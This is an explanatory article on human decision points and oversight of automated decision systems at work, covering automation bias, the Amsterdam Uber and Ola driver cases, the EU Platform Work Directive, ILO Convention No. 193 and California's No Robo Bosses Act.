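# Human decision points in regulated AI at work

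## What a human decision point is

A human decision point is a step at which a rule requires a person, not the AI system, to decide before or while something happens. For example, a warehouse uses software to record how quickly each worker picks orders, and the software flags a worker for dismissal because the recorded rate has dropped below a threshold. Under the rules that bind the company, the software cannot end anyone's employment, so a manager has to decide. Such rules may come from a statute, a technical standard, a union contract or an international agreement. They may also cover decisions in other settings, such as whether to recall a patient after a scan, restart a robot or release a new AI model.

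The warehouse software is an automated decision system, which is software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to help or replace a person's decision. When employers use such software to assign, monitor, rate, pay, discipline or dismiss workers, researchers call it algorithmic management. Human oversight is broader than a decision point because it is the duty to have people understand, watch, override and stop an AI system. A company can have many staff watching dashboards without requiring any of them to make a decision, and requiring a signature on every dismissal does not fulfil the duty of oversight if nobody it employs understands the software.

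In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report that more than forty US government policies require human involvement in algorithmic decisions. They also found that policymakers rarely specify what they want the person to do, and without that nobody can tell whether adding the person has worked.

### Four moments

A person can decide before anyone installs or releases a system. In the warehouse, somebody chooses whether to buy the software, whether it may count toilet trips as idle time, and how low a worker's rate must fall before the software flags it. These choices govern thousands of later cases that the person making them has not yet seen.

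The manager in the example decides at a different moment, before an individual decision takes effect. The manager can see the person's name and record, but the work is repetitive, and the same manager may face forty flags in one morning.

People can also intervene while the system runs. Suppose a site supervisor notices that the software has flagged half the night shift after a scanner fault, and switches the flagging off. The supervisor didn't have to approve each flag, but could stop the flagging altogether.

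The last decision point is the appeal. It fits the definition a little awkwardly because the dismissal has already happened, and it counts only where the person who hears it decides whether the dismissal stands. An appeal can give the dismissed worker the job back, whereas an audit may only spare later workers a faulty flag. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that a person who reviews logs every week corrects the system's future behaviour but leaves past decisions unchanged.

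When human involvement matters most depends on how quickly a system must act. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the use of personal data in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats real-time supervision as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. This is true of a dismissal, which can wait a day, but not of a car's automatic emergency braking. As Baum and Laux observe, the human contribution to braking has to come earlier, when someone sets the distance or sensitivity at which the brakes engage.

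### In the loop, on the loop, and levels of automation

Lawyers and engineers usually describe these arrangements as a loop. Crootof and colleagues call a person "in the loop" who takes part in a particular algorithmic decision, and "on the loop" who oversees the process. Baum and Laux find the image too vague and replace it with a causal test. A person in the loop is a gate, meaning that the process produces no decision without their contribution. A person on the loop is a switch, meaning that the process runs to its end by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result. The two definitions can classify the same person differently. A manager with two days to veto a dismissal takes part in that particular decision, and so might be "in the loop" for Crootof and colleagues, but is "on the loop" under the causal test.

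An older vocabulary comes from engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, in which an operator supervises a machine that can do part of the work alone. The report gave rise to a ten-step scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised in 2000. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the scale as running from a computer that offers no assistance to one that makes every decision without human input. Four of the middle steps would work as follows in the warehouse.

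| Level | What the software does | If the manager does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Recommends dismissal; the manager writes and sends the notice | The worker stays |
| 5 | Drafts the notice and sends it once the manager approves | The worker stays |
| 6 | Announces the dismissal and sends the notice after two days unless the manager vetoes it | The worker loses the job |
| 7 | Sends the notice at once, then informs the manager | The worker has already lost the job |

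If a manager is too ill, busy or indifferent to respond to a proposed dismissal, the worker keeps the job at level 5 but loses it at level 6. The step between these levels looks small on an engineer's scale, and the manager's screen might differ by only one button. At level 7, the only decision point left is an appeal.

A single number also may not show which stages of a decision are automated. The 2000 revision separated four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The warehouse software might gather and analyse the information alone, leaving only the choice to the manager. The manager then formally makes the decision, but about a worker whom the software has already measured, ranked and labelled. The EDPS emphasises this point because a recommendation depends on earlier choices about which data matter.

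### Reasons for keeping a person

The most familiar reason for a human decision point is to catch errors. A manager may know that a worker's scanner was broken, or that the worker spent the week training a new colleague. Lawmakers who rely on this reason tend to assume that combining humans and machines combines their strengths. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A badly designed combination can be as slow as a human and as rigid as a machine.

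Accountability is a separate aim, because someone should have to answer for the dismissal, in court if necessary. Dignity is another, since a worker may reasonably object to losing a livelihood without a human considering the matter, even if the software got the facts right. A further aim is consent, which concerns the public as a whole. Bainbridge (1983) remarked in *Ironies of Automation*, a short article on the operators of industrial plants, that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component, however efficient they were.

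Bargaining power gets less attention in the legal literature, though Crootof and colleagues do include "warm body" roles, which exist to preserve jobs. If a process cannot run without a qualified person, that person can refuse to run it, and a union can negotiate over the terms. This power depends on the worker's skill as well as their presence. Bainbridge described operators who had lost their skilled work to automation and insisted on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the job no longer supported. A rule that preserves a job while its skilled work disappears may leave the worker with little bargaining power.

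Finally, people want to be able to stop a machine, either to interrupt one harmful action or to shut down a whole system in an emergency. Speed and a working control matter more for this than deliberation.

These aims can conflict when someone designs the job. A manager's signature on the dismissal form may satisfy a demand for accountability without catching errors, if the manager sees only a score. A meeting with the worker may serve dignity even if it cannot change the outcome. Some policies require a person in order to slow a process down, which suits a dismissal but would be dangerous in an emergency stop. Bainbridge argued that where a failure develops within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will do, and that if engineers cannot build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Where failures develop that fast, requiring a person to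 trigger the stop might reassure the public or save a job while making an accident more likely.

### How a decision turns into a signature

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows that it is wrong. Even a conscientious person may give the output too much weight because the system seems expert or because its recommendation framed the choice from the start. In 2017, police in Durham, England, deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement alone does not prove bias, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Trust differs from bias in that it rests on corroboration, the support a person finds for an output in the underlying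 data or other evidence. A warehouse manager who checks a worker's scan records and finds three slow weeks has corroboration, while one who finds a week of scanner faults and dismisses the worker anyway shows automation bias.

Rubber-stamping means approving what a system proposes without examining it. A manager who thinks the software is worthless may still approve forty dismissals in a morning because the schedule allows a minute for each, or because refusal requires a written defence and approval does not. People may also approve out of fear; the EDPS notes that they hesitate to override a recommendation that may later prove correct. Baum and Laux conclude that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but provides no oversight. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used to hire or manage workers, and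 Baum and Laux read it as requiring more than that click. Legal scholars writing for Verfassungsblog (2025) see the same danger across EU technology law, where rules that require human involvement may produce only the appearance of oversight.

Bainbridge explained why even willing people struggle in these jobs. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not automate. The operator mostly watches, but must take over when something fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual, and the operator's skill has faded from months of disuse. Watching is also hard, because the company installed the computer to decide better or faster than a person and now asks a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers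 without noticing them. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the same new kind of job in the United States, with very high responsibility and very little to do. In the warehouse the decline may take a generation of managers, because those who once worked on the floor can still tell a slow picker from a blocked aisle. Successors who have only read scores have nothing to compare them with.

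When such an arrangement fails, the blame often lands on the nearest person, whom Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, the human operator protects the technological system by absorbing moral and legal responsibility, despite having had little control over the system. Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, but they were relying on misleading readings, in a control room with no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know. Newspapers reported human error. Crootof and colleagues add the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017 after its crew lost track of which station was steering, killing ten sailors. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide,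 then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a later legal and technical analysis, proposes that courts and legislators look at how a set-up was built before they assign responsibility, because its failures are often outside the person's control.

### Five questions

A job title or a line in a policy reveals little about this, so it is better to ask five questions. They apply to a cancer scan or a robot as well as to a dismissal.

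1. Which decision does the rule keep for a person? A law may reserve dismissal for a manager and leave the allocation of shifts to software, which can push a worker out by offering no hours.

2. At what moment does the person decide: before release or installation, before each decision, during operation, or afterwards?

3. Who decides, and with what knowledge, time and authority? Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, command of oneself (a tired person lacks it) and the intention to do the job properly. Authority is easy to leave out. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied, as the EDPS recounts.

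4. What happens if the person refuses or does nothing? The worker may keep the job or lose it by default. The manager who refuses may face no consequence, or may have to explain every departure from the software to a superior.

5. Who checks? The manager who approves dismissals is badly placed to judge whether the approvals are any good. Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent should review the overall pattern, and a checklist from the EDPS (2026) ties the strength of such arrangements to the risk for the people affected. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist also asks for logs, a route of appeal and an analysis of causes after a failure. With those records an outsider could find out whether the manager ever said no, and what happened to the worker when they did.

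## Drivers dismissed by software: the Amsterdam cases and the 2026 labour treaty

Between 2018 and 2020, Uber closed the accounts of four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, for alleged fraud. Its messages to three of them gave no details of the alleged fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Uber told all four that the decision was final. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that one driver was accused of making irregular trips and another of using software to manipulate the driver app. Uber did not treat its drivers as employees, so ordinary dismissal law gave them little protection. With the help of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, they went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and relied on data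 protection law instead. Their case depended on whether anyone at Uber had really made the decision.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Following the legal scholars Mendoza and Bygrave, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) sets out four conditions for this right: there is a decision, it rests on automated data processing, it rests on that processing alone, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. A driver who loses an account loses a contract and an income, which easily satisfies the last condition. Most of the litigation has been about the word "solely".

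Under the article's exceptions, a company may leave such a decision to software if the person has consented, if a contract makes it necessary, or if EU or national law authorises it. The company must then let the person state their view, contest the decision and ask a human to reconsider it, as *The Ola & Uber judgments* explains (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

A person can therefore enter the process either before a decision takes effect or afterwards. If someone at the company makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply. If an exception lets the software decide, someone reviews the result afterwards if the worker asks. Companies have a strong reason to prefer the first arrangement. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but the Amsterdam appeal court has limited that entitlement to decisions covered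 by Article 22. A company that has a person make the final decision may therefore avoid both the prohibition and the duty to explain.

European regulators anticipated this in guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if employees rubber-stamp it, and that expects the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. This standard is harder to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the required level of human involvement remains unclear and that outsiders can rarely prove that a human made a decision. The driver sees a message on a phone, while the company holds the logs and knows who the reviewers are.

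A German credit case offers a way around the problem. Schufa, a private agency, scores people's creditworthiness, and banks use the scores when deciding whether to lend. In March 2023 Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, proposed treating the score itself as the decision where the lender consistently "draws strongly" on it. The court adopted his approach in December 2023. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, reads Pikamäe's opinion as covering any algorithm that predominantly influences a decision. On that reasoning, a fraud score could count as the decision to dismiss a driver if managers almost always followed it, even if every notice carried a manager's name. The court did not specify how often a score must be followed for this to apply. California's "solely" and "primarily" tests are attempts to draw a similar line in legislation.

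### Two courts and one team of reviewers

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that people had made Uber's decisions to close drivers' accounts. Uber said that its software detected signs of fraud and passed them to a specialised team, which investigated. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* records that two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. The drivers did not contest this description, and under Dutch civil procedure a court treats an uncontested statement as proven. The judges therefore never examined what the two employees did. The following month, Gellert and colleagues considered the case clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions.

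Drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, had more success that month. Ola's software imposed a financial penalty on a driver, without human involvement, whenever it classified a ride as invalid. The court found that these penalties significantly affected the drivers and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria behind them. Gellert and colleagues knew of no court in Europe that had previously recognised a right to such an explanation. Drivers lost their claims about most of the other systems, including Ola's allocation of trips and Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, because they had not shown a serious enough effect.

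The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed much of this on 4 April 2023. It heard about the same team, two reviewers and internal protocols, but looked for evidence that the reviewers had affected the decisions. Uber stated in its privacy notice that it used automated decision-making to deactivate users for fraud. Its notices to the drivers were general and mentioned no concrete conduct. According to passages of the judgment quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, the team worked in Kraków, Poland, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its members had. The case summary in WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples of, or figures on, drivers the team had contacted between a temporary block and a final decision. The court found that Uber had failed to show that the review was "much more than a purely symbolic act", and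 ruled for three of the four drivers.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had held an interview before closing the account. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court thought it made real human intervention plausible enough.

An interview is good evidence that somebody paid attention to the case, but weaker evidence that the driver could have changed the outcome. A company could respond to the ruling by adding a short scripted call to every dismissal. BDK Advokati draw the stricter lesson that the person who intervenes must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The two Uber rulings differ largely in how much proof they required. In 2021 the court accepted Uber's description of its team, but in 2023 Uber had to support it with evidence. Drivers cannot see what the reviewers did, so a right that depends on it gives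 them little protection unless the company has to produce the evidence.

In three judgments on the same day, the appeal court also widened the range of automated decisions to include ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings and fraud probability scores. It ordered Uber and Ola to disclose which factors their systems used and roughly how much weight each carried, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), called the result a partial victory, because workers get no explanation under the ruling if a human makes the final decision on an algorithm's advice. Metikoš prefers the reading of Austria's data protection authority, which granted a request for an explanation in 2020 without requiring full automation.

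The drivers still had to wait for their information after the April ruling. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a Dutch court found Uber had not complied with the ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. By then, at least three years had passed since Uber closed the drivers' accounts.

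Six other drivers had won more in 2021, when the District Court ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate them. ADCU's *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers* presents this as the first court order to overturn an automated dismissal. But it was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not respond, so the court did not rule on what counts as human involvement. One of the six had also lost a licence to drive, because Uber routinely reported dismissals to Transport for London, the city's transport regulator. A magistrates' court had to order the regulator to restore the licence.

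British drivers would now have to argue a different case. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that recent UK legislation permits most solely automated decisions by default, unless they rely on especially sensitive categories of personal data. The company must inform the person, hear their objections and provide human intervention if they challenge the decision, so for most dismissals the law guarantees human involvement only afterwards. The legislation defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and a minister may specify what that means.

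### The fine for suspending first

The 2023 ruling was about permanent dismissal. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions that included temporary suspensions, which come much earlier in the process than dismissal. The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated in the case and describes the decision in *Automated decisions* (2026). A French human rights group had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

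Uber suspended some of the drivers after its systems flagged them for apparently taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips they did not intend to complete, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber says that these suspensions were usually brief, that a person reviewed every permanent removal, and that the fine is disproportionate. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The company plans to appeal.

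Uber's point about brevity has some force, since a driver loses far less from an hour's suspension than from a dismissal. But a suspended driver cannot earn anything and cannot know how long the suspension will last. On the ten-step scale of automation, this is level 7, where the machine acts and a person learns of it later. If the authority's decision survives the appeal, even a careful human review afterwards will not make up for a suspension that software imposed alone.

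Another case would extend Article 22 well beyond dismissal. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, listed in the Dutch courts' register (Rechtspraak), a foundation claims that Uber also breaches the article when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver to offer it to. These decisions determine a driver's income, but Uber makes them continuously and within seconds, so nobody could examine each one in advance. If the claim succeeds, Uber would have to change how the systems work or find an exception that covers them. Adding a reviewer to approve thousands of ride offers an hour would not be enough, because that person would be the kind of symbolic participant that the appeal court rejected.

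### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) addresses several of these difficulties. Its rules on automated management protect people who work through digital platforms, whether or not they are employees. The rules cover decisions that software makes or supports, so a platform can no longer avoid them by showing that a person acted on the software's advice.

A platform must tell workers which automated systems it uses to monitor them or make decisions about them. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or to do anything equally damaging. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and the worker can discuss them with a contact person who has the training and authority for that job. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to give a precise, reasoned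 written reply. If it finds that it has infringed the worker's rights, it must correct the decision, also within two weeks, or pay compensation if correction is impossible.

Under the Directive, the people who oversee the software must also have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how automated decisions affect its workers and involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation.

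The rules require a human to take the decision but do not specify what that person must read or set a minimum time to spend on it, so a company could satisfy the wording with a hurried click. The duty to give written reasons makes this riskier, because someone must commit to an account of the facts that the worker can dispute within days. The rules on reasons and review also exclude people who count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online marketplaces, which has its own complaint procedure. That exclusion could affect some self-employed workers.

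Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. The deadline binds governments, and a courier in a country that has missed it generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. National judges should interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they cannot impose a two-week deadline that their parliament has not enacted. The GDPR already applies in every member state without being written into national law.

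### Convention No. 193

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote. On 12 June 2026 its annual conference adopted the first global treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, covers businesses that use automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work, online or in a physical place. It protects their workers whatever their employment status, in both the formal and the informal economy. A state may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where they raise substantial special problems, but it must first consult employers' and workers' organisations and report its reasons to the ILO afterwards.

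Article 13 requires platforms to tell workers, before they start, about any automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work, and how far these systems affect their conditions and access to work. Platforms must also tell workers' organisations.

Article 15 applies once a system has generated a decision. On request and "without unreasonable delay", the worker can obtain a written explanation of any significant decision that harms their working arrangements or access to work. The worker can also obtain "a review of decisions, as appropriate", but only for decisions involving unpaid money, suspension, deactivation or termination. If the software offers a courier fewer and fewer deliveries, the courier could therefore demand an explanation but might have no right to a review.

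The text is looser than the right to human review that commentators often describe. A separate paragraph requires states to ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" when they provide explanations and reviews, but it does not specify what the person does or whether they can reverse the decision. The Convention does not require a person to decide before the software suspends someone, sets no deadline in days, and lets states take a worker's employment status into account. However, Article 15 covers decisions "generated" by an automated system, without the word "solely", so it might include a recommendation that a manager adopts unchanged. National courts and the ILO's supervisors will have to settle that.

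The United States objected to a prescriptive, binding treaty. Ratifying is a long commitment, because a state cannot begin to withdraw until ten years after the Convention first enters into force. But Article 15 prescribes rather little, and states may carry out the Convention through legislation, collective agreements or court decisions. Unions and Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, complained that the protections were too weak. The phrase "as appropriate" supports their complaint, since a government could use it to justify a very thin review. The complaint applies less to the Convention's broad coverage of self-employed and informal workers, who in many countries have no procedure of any kind.

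The Convention enters into force twelve months after the ILO registers two ratifications, and it binds only the states that have ratified it. It cannot bind anyone before June 2027. Every ILO member, including those that voted against it, must submit it to its parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year of adoption.

The ILO supervises governments mainly through reports and publicity, and it cannot fine a platform or reopen a courier's account. States that ratify the Convention report regularly on how they apply it, under article 22 of the ILO's constitution. A committee of independent legal experts examines the reports, along with comments from unions and employers, and publishes its criticisms. Each year a committee of the conference calls some governments to answer in public. Unions and employers' organisations can file a formal representation against a state, and a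 more serious complaint can lead to a commission of inquiry. If a government ignores the commission's findings, the ILO can recommend action by its other members, as it did against Myanmar in 2000 and Belarus in 2023. Proposed international AI agencies would face a similar problem, because they would also depend on governments to act against companies.

In practice, the treaty will affect platform workers through national law. A critical report from the ILO's experts may help a union press for better legislation or give a judge a reason to interpret a statute in workers' favour, but it will arrive long after an individual worker's suspension.

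### A courier locked out on a Friday

Suppose a courier delivers meals by bicycle in an EU country that has put the Directive into national law and where the Convention is in force. At seven on a Friday evening, the platform's software detects three long detours, flags them as an attempt to inflate the distance and earn more, and locks the courier's account. The courier took the detours because a bridge on the usual route was closed for repairs.

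The platform has probably already violated the GDPR, unless it can show that an exception applies. It might argue that its contract with the courier makes instant suspension necessary. If that argument succeeds, the courier can still ask for a human to review the suspension and can explain about the bridge, and the platform normally has a month to act on the request. If the platform instead says that an employee approved the suspension, the courier faces the same problem of proof as the Uber drivers.

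Under the Directive, the software may alert an employee at seven o'clock, but the courier keeps working until that employee decides. The platform must therefore pay somebody to be on duty on Friday evenings or accept the risk of a few inflated fares. If the employee suspends the account, the platform must give the courier written reasons that day. If the courier asks for a review on Monday, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

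The Convention does not clearly forbid the automatic suspension. It entitles the courier to request a written explanation and a review afterwards, with a person involved in some appropriate way.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | Convention No. 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the suspension | A person must decide, unless an exception applies | A person must decide | No clear requirement |
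| Written reasons | On request, for solely automated decisions; normally within a month | By the day the suspension takes effect | On request, without unreasonable delay |
| Review | By a person on request, where an exception applies; normally within a month | On request; written reply within two weeks | On request, "as appropriate", without unreasonable delay |
| Who can enforce it | Data protection authorities and courts | National authorities and courts | National authorities and courts; the ILO supervises the state |

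None of the three expressly reopens the account while the courier waits for the review, and two weeks is a long time for someone who is paid by the delivery. The decision at seven o'clock protects this courier most, provided that the employee on duty has a map showing the closed bridge and time to check it.

### Employees outside the platforms

These rules would protect a warehouse worker whom software flags for slow picking less than they would protect a courier. The warehouse is not a digital labour platform, so neither the Directive nor the Convention applies. The GDPR does apply, but because a manager signs the dismissal, Article 22 may not cover it unless the worker can show that the signature was a formality.

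*Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, an article on Wolters Kluwer's labour law blog, argues that the Convention should serve as a benchmark for such workplaces as well. It cites a 2025 survey of 6,047 managers in six countries by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. About 90% of the managers in the United States, and 79% on average in the European countries, worked at firms that used at least one algorithmic management tool. Nearly two-thirds of managers who used such tools had at least one concern about their trustworthiness. The survey shows that the technology has spread far beyond ride-hailing, but it does not measure how many firms use software to dismiss people, because it counts scheduling and time-recording software alongside more intrusive systems.

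The argument for extension is that workers need an explanation and a review because a system has shaped a decision about their livelihood in a way they cannot see, and this can happen to a warehouse employee as easily as to a courier. The legal scholar Guy Davidov holds that labour protections should apply wherever the vulnerabilities they address are found. The ILO's 2011 convention on domestic workers is also a precedent, because it dealt with problems that the organisation later addressed for workers in general.

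David Cabrelli, another legal scholar, argues that labour law has several justifications, so a shared vulnerability does not prove that every workplace needs the same rules. The software may have less influence in a conventional firm, and employees may already have access to a grievance procedure, a union representative or a tribunal. These differences are a good reason to adapt the review to the workplace, but not to omit it. A tribunal usually hears a case months after the worker has left, and an internal appeal achieves little if the manager who hears it has only the same score to rely on.

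## California's law on firing and discipline by AI

Employment in California is normally "at will", so a warehouse can dismiss a picker at any time without giving a reason. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which restricts employers' use of software to discipline or dismiss employees from 1 July 2027. It covers ordinary workplaces, which the EU's Platform Work Directive and the ILO's new convention leave out. CDF Labor Law, a firm that represents employers, notes in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that the act binds public and private employers of any size.

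### Two levels of reliance

The act covers automated decision systems built on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI if their scores, classifications or recommendations materially affect people. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), excludes spam filters, calculators, databases and a few similar tools. The act therefore covers software that labels someone "chronically absent", but not the database of missed shifts that the software reads. The software need not be sophisticated. According to a legal commentary in the National Law Review, attendance analytics, productivity scores and customer-rating systems will probably qualify if they feed into personnel decisions.

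California's law bars employers from relying solely on an AI system to discipline or dismiss anyone. Article 22 of the GDPR likewise restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and companies have tried to satisfy it by having a manager sign off. To address that practice, California's second rule requires an employer that relies primarily on the system's output to direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss the employee.

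If the reviewer does nothing, therefore, the employer cannot use the output. That protects the job less than it would in Europe, because an at-will employer needs no other reason to dismiss someone. It could disregard the software's report and dismiss the picker anyway, although it might have trouble persuading a court that the report played no part.

An employer that relies primarily on an automated system to fire or discipline an employee must give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state in plain language that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output. It must also name a person to contact and state that retaliation is illegal. On request, the employer must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used.

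### A worker on protected leave

Another commentary in the National Law Review illustrates the act with software that reviews timecards and reports an employee as chronically absent when the employee was on protected leave. Suppose the employee is a warehouse picker who missed eleven shifts while caring for a parent after a stroke, and the warehouse had approved the leave.

If the software sends the dismissal notice itself, the warehouse has relied solely on it and broken the law. Suppose instead that a manager receives the report and plans to act on it, with no other complaint against the picker. The warehouse is then relying primarily on the software, so someone must corroborate the decision. The reviewer finds the approved leave in the personnel file. The software counted the shifts correctly, but "chronic absence" is a misleading description of them, so the warehouse is not allowed to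 use the report.

State law would already prohibit the warehouse from dismissing the picker for taking family leave. SB 947 adds a check while the picker is still being paid, so they may never need to bring a claim.

Suppose an outside contractor administers the leave, and the reviewer sees only the timecards the software used, which are also missing the eleven shifts. The act allows the reviewer to corroborate the decision with the data behind the output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information". It lists personnel files, supervisors' evaluations, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews as examples but requires none of them. On a plain reading, the reviewer can compare the dates, find that they match and approve the dismissal. The picker then receives an accurate notice that a human corroborated the output.

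The picker could still argue that the review was inadequate, because the act requires the reviewer to corroborate "the decision" and eleven blank timecards do not show that the absences justified a dismissal. A reviewer who knows that timecards never record why someone was away should perhaps find the output incomplete. The state's Labor Commissioner or a court could adopt that reading, but the act's text does not make it certain.

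The description of the data might help more. The picker would recognise the dates and could tell the contact person about the leave. The act does not require that person to have the power to reverse the dismissal. It also sets no deadline for a reply and creates no right of appeal. A courier under the Platform Work Directive would get a reasoned reply within two weeks.

### What counts as corroboration

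Courts usually look for corroboration in a separate source. California's criminal law, for example, allows a conviction on an accomplice's testimony only if other evidence connects the defendant with the crime, so the accomplice repeating the same story would not be enough.

SB 947 once came closer to that standard. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in June, in *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation". Legislators removed those words before the final votes at the end of August and added the permission to use the system's own data. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, promised "independent verification" in a May press release, *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), but only "verification" in August, in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to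 Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) still reported that the reviewer must bring separate evidence, which the enacted text does not require.

How much this matters depends on what the system recorded. The committee's analysis describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to rate drivers' safety. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost bonuses as a result. A reviewer who watched the system's video would probably have seen the other car and recognised the mistake. The timecards in the picker's case contain only dates and hours. A reviewer who rechecked them could find a miscounted shift, but not the reason for an absence or an error in the hours caused by a faulty scanner.

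The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026) that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the statute. That is a fair reading of "corroborate", which requires looking at some data. But a reviewer who spends thirty seconds matching eleven dates has looked at the data, and the act sets no minimum review time.

### The bill that the governor vetoed

McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, passed the legislature in September 2025, and Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. It covered more people and more uses of software. The final text, in the California Legislature's *Bill Text* (2025), would have required employers to warn workers at least 30 days before introducing a system that would affect decisions about them, including decisions on pay, schedules, promotion and task assignments. Employers would also have had to tell job applicants if they used such a system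 in hiring.

SB 7 called for human review only of discipline, dismissal and the deactivation of workers' accounts. Its rules on notice and customer ratings also covered hiring and promotion, and commentators sometimes say that its human review requirement did too. The reviewer had a weaker role than under SB 947, because SB 7 did not specify what would happen if the reviewer disagreed with the software.

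| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | 30 days for workers; separate notice to applicants | None |
| The reviewer's task | Review the output and other relevant information, "if any" | Corroborate the decision from the system's data or other information |
| If the reviewer finds the output wrong | No stated consequence | The employer may not use the output |
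| Customer ratings | Not as the only or main input | No specific limit |
| Access to data | A copy of the last 12 months, once a year | A description |

In his veto message, printed in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2026), Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even "the most innocuous tools". He defended customer ratings as a possible way to reward good employees. He shared McNerney's concern about automated dismissals, but wanted to see first how well the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules would work.

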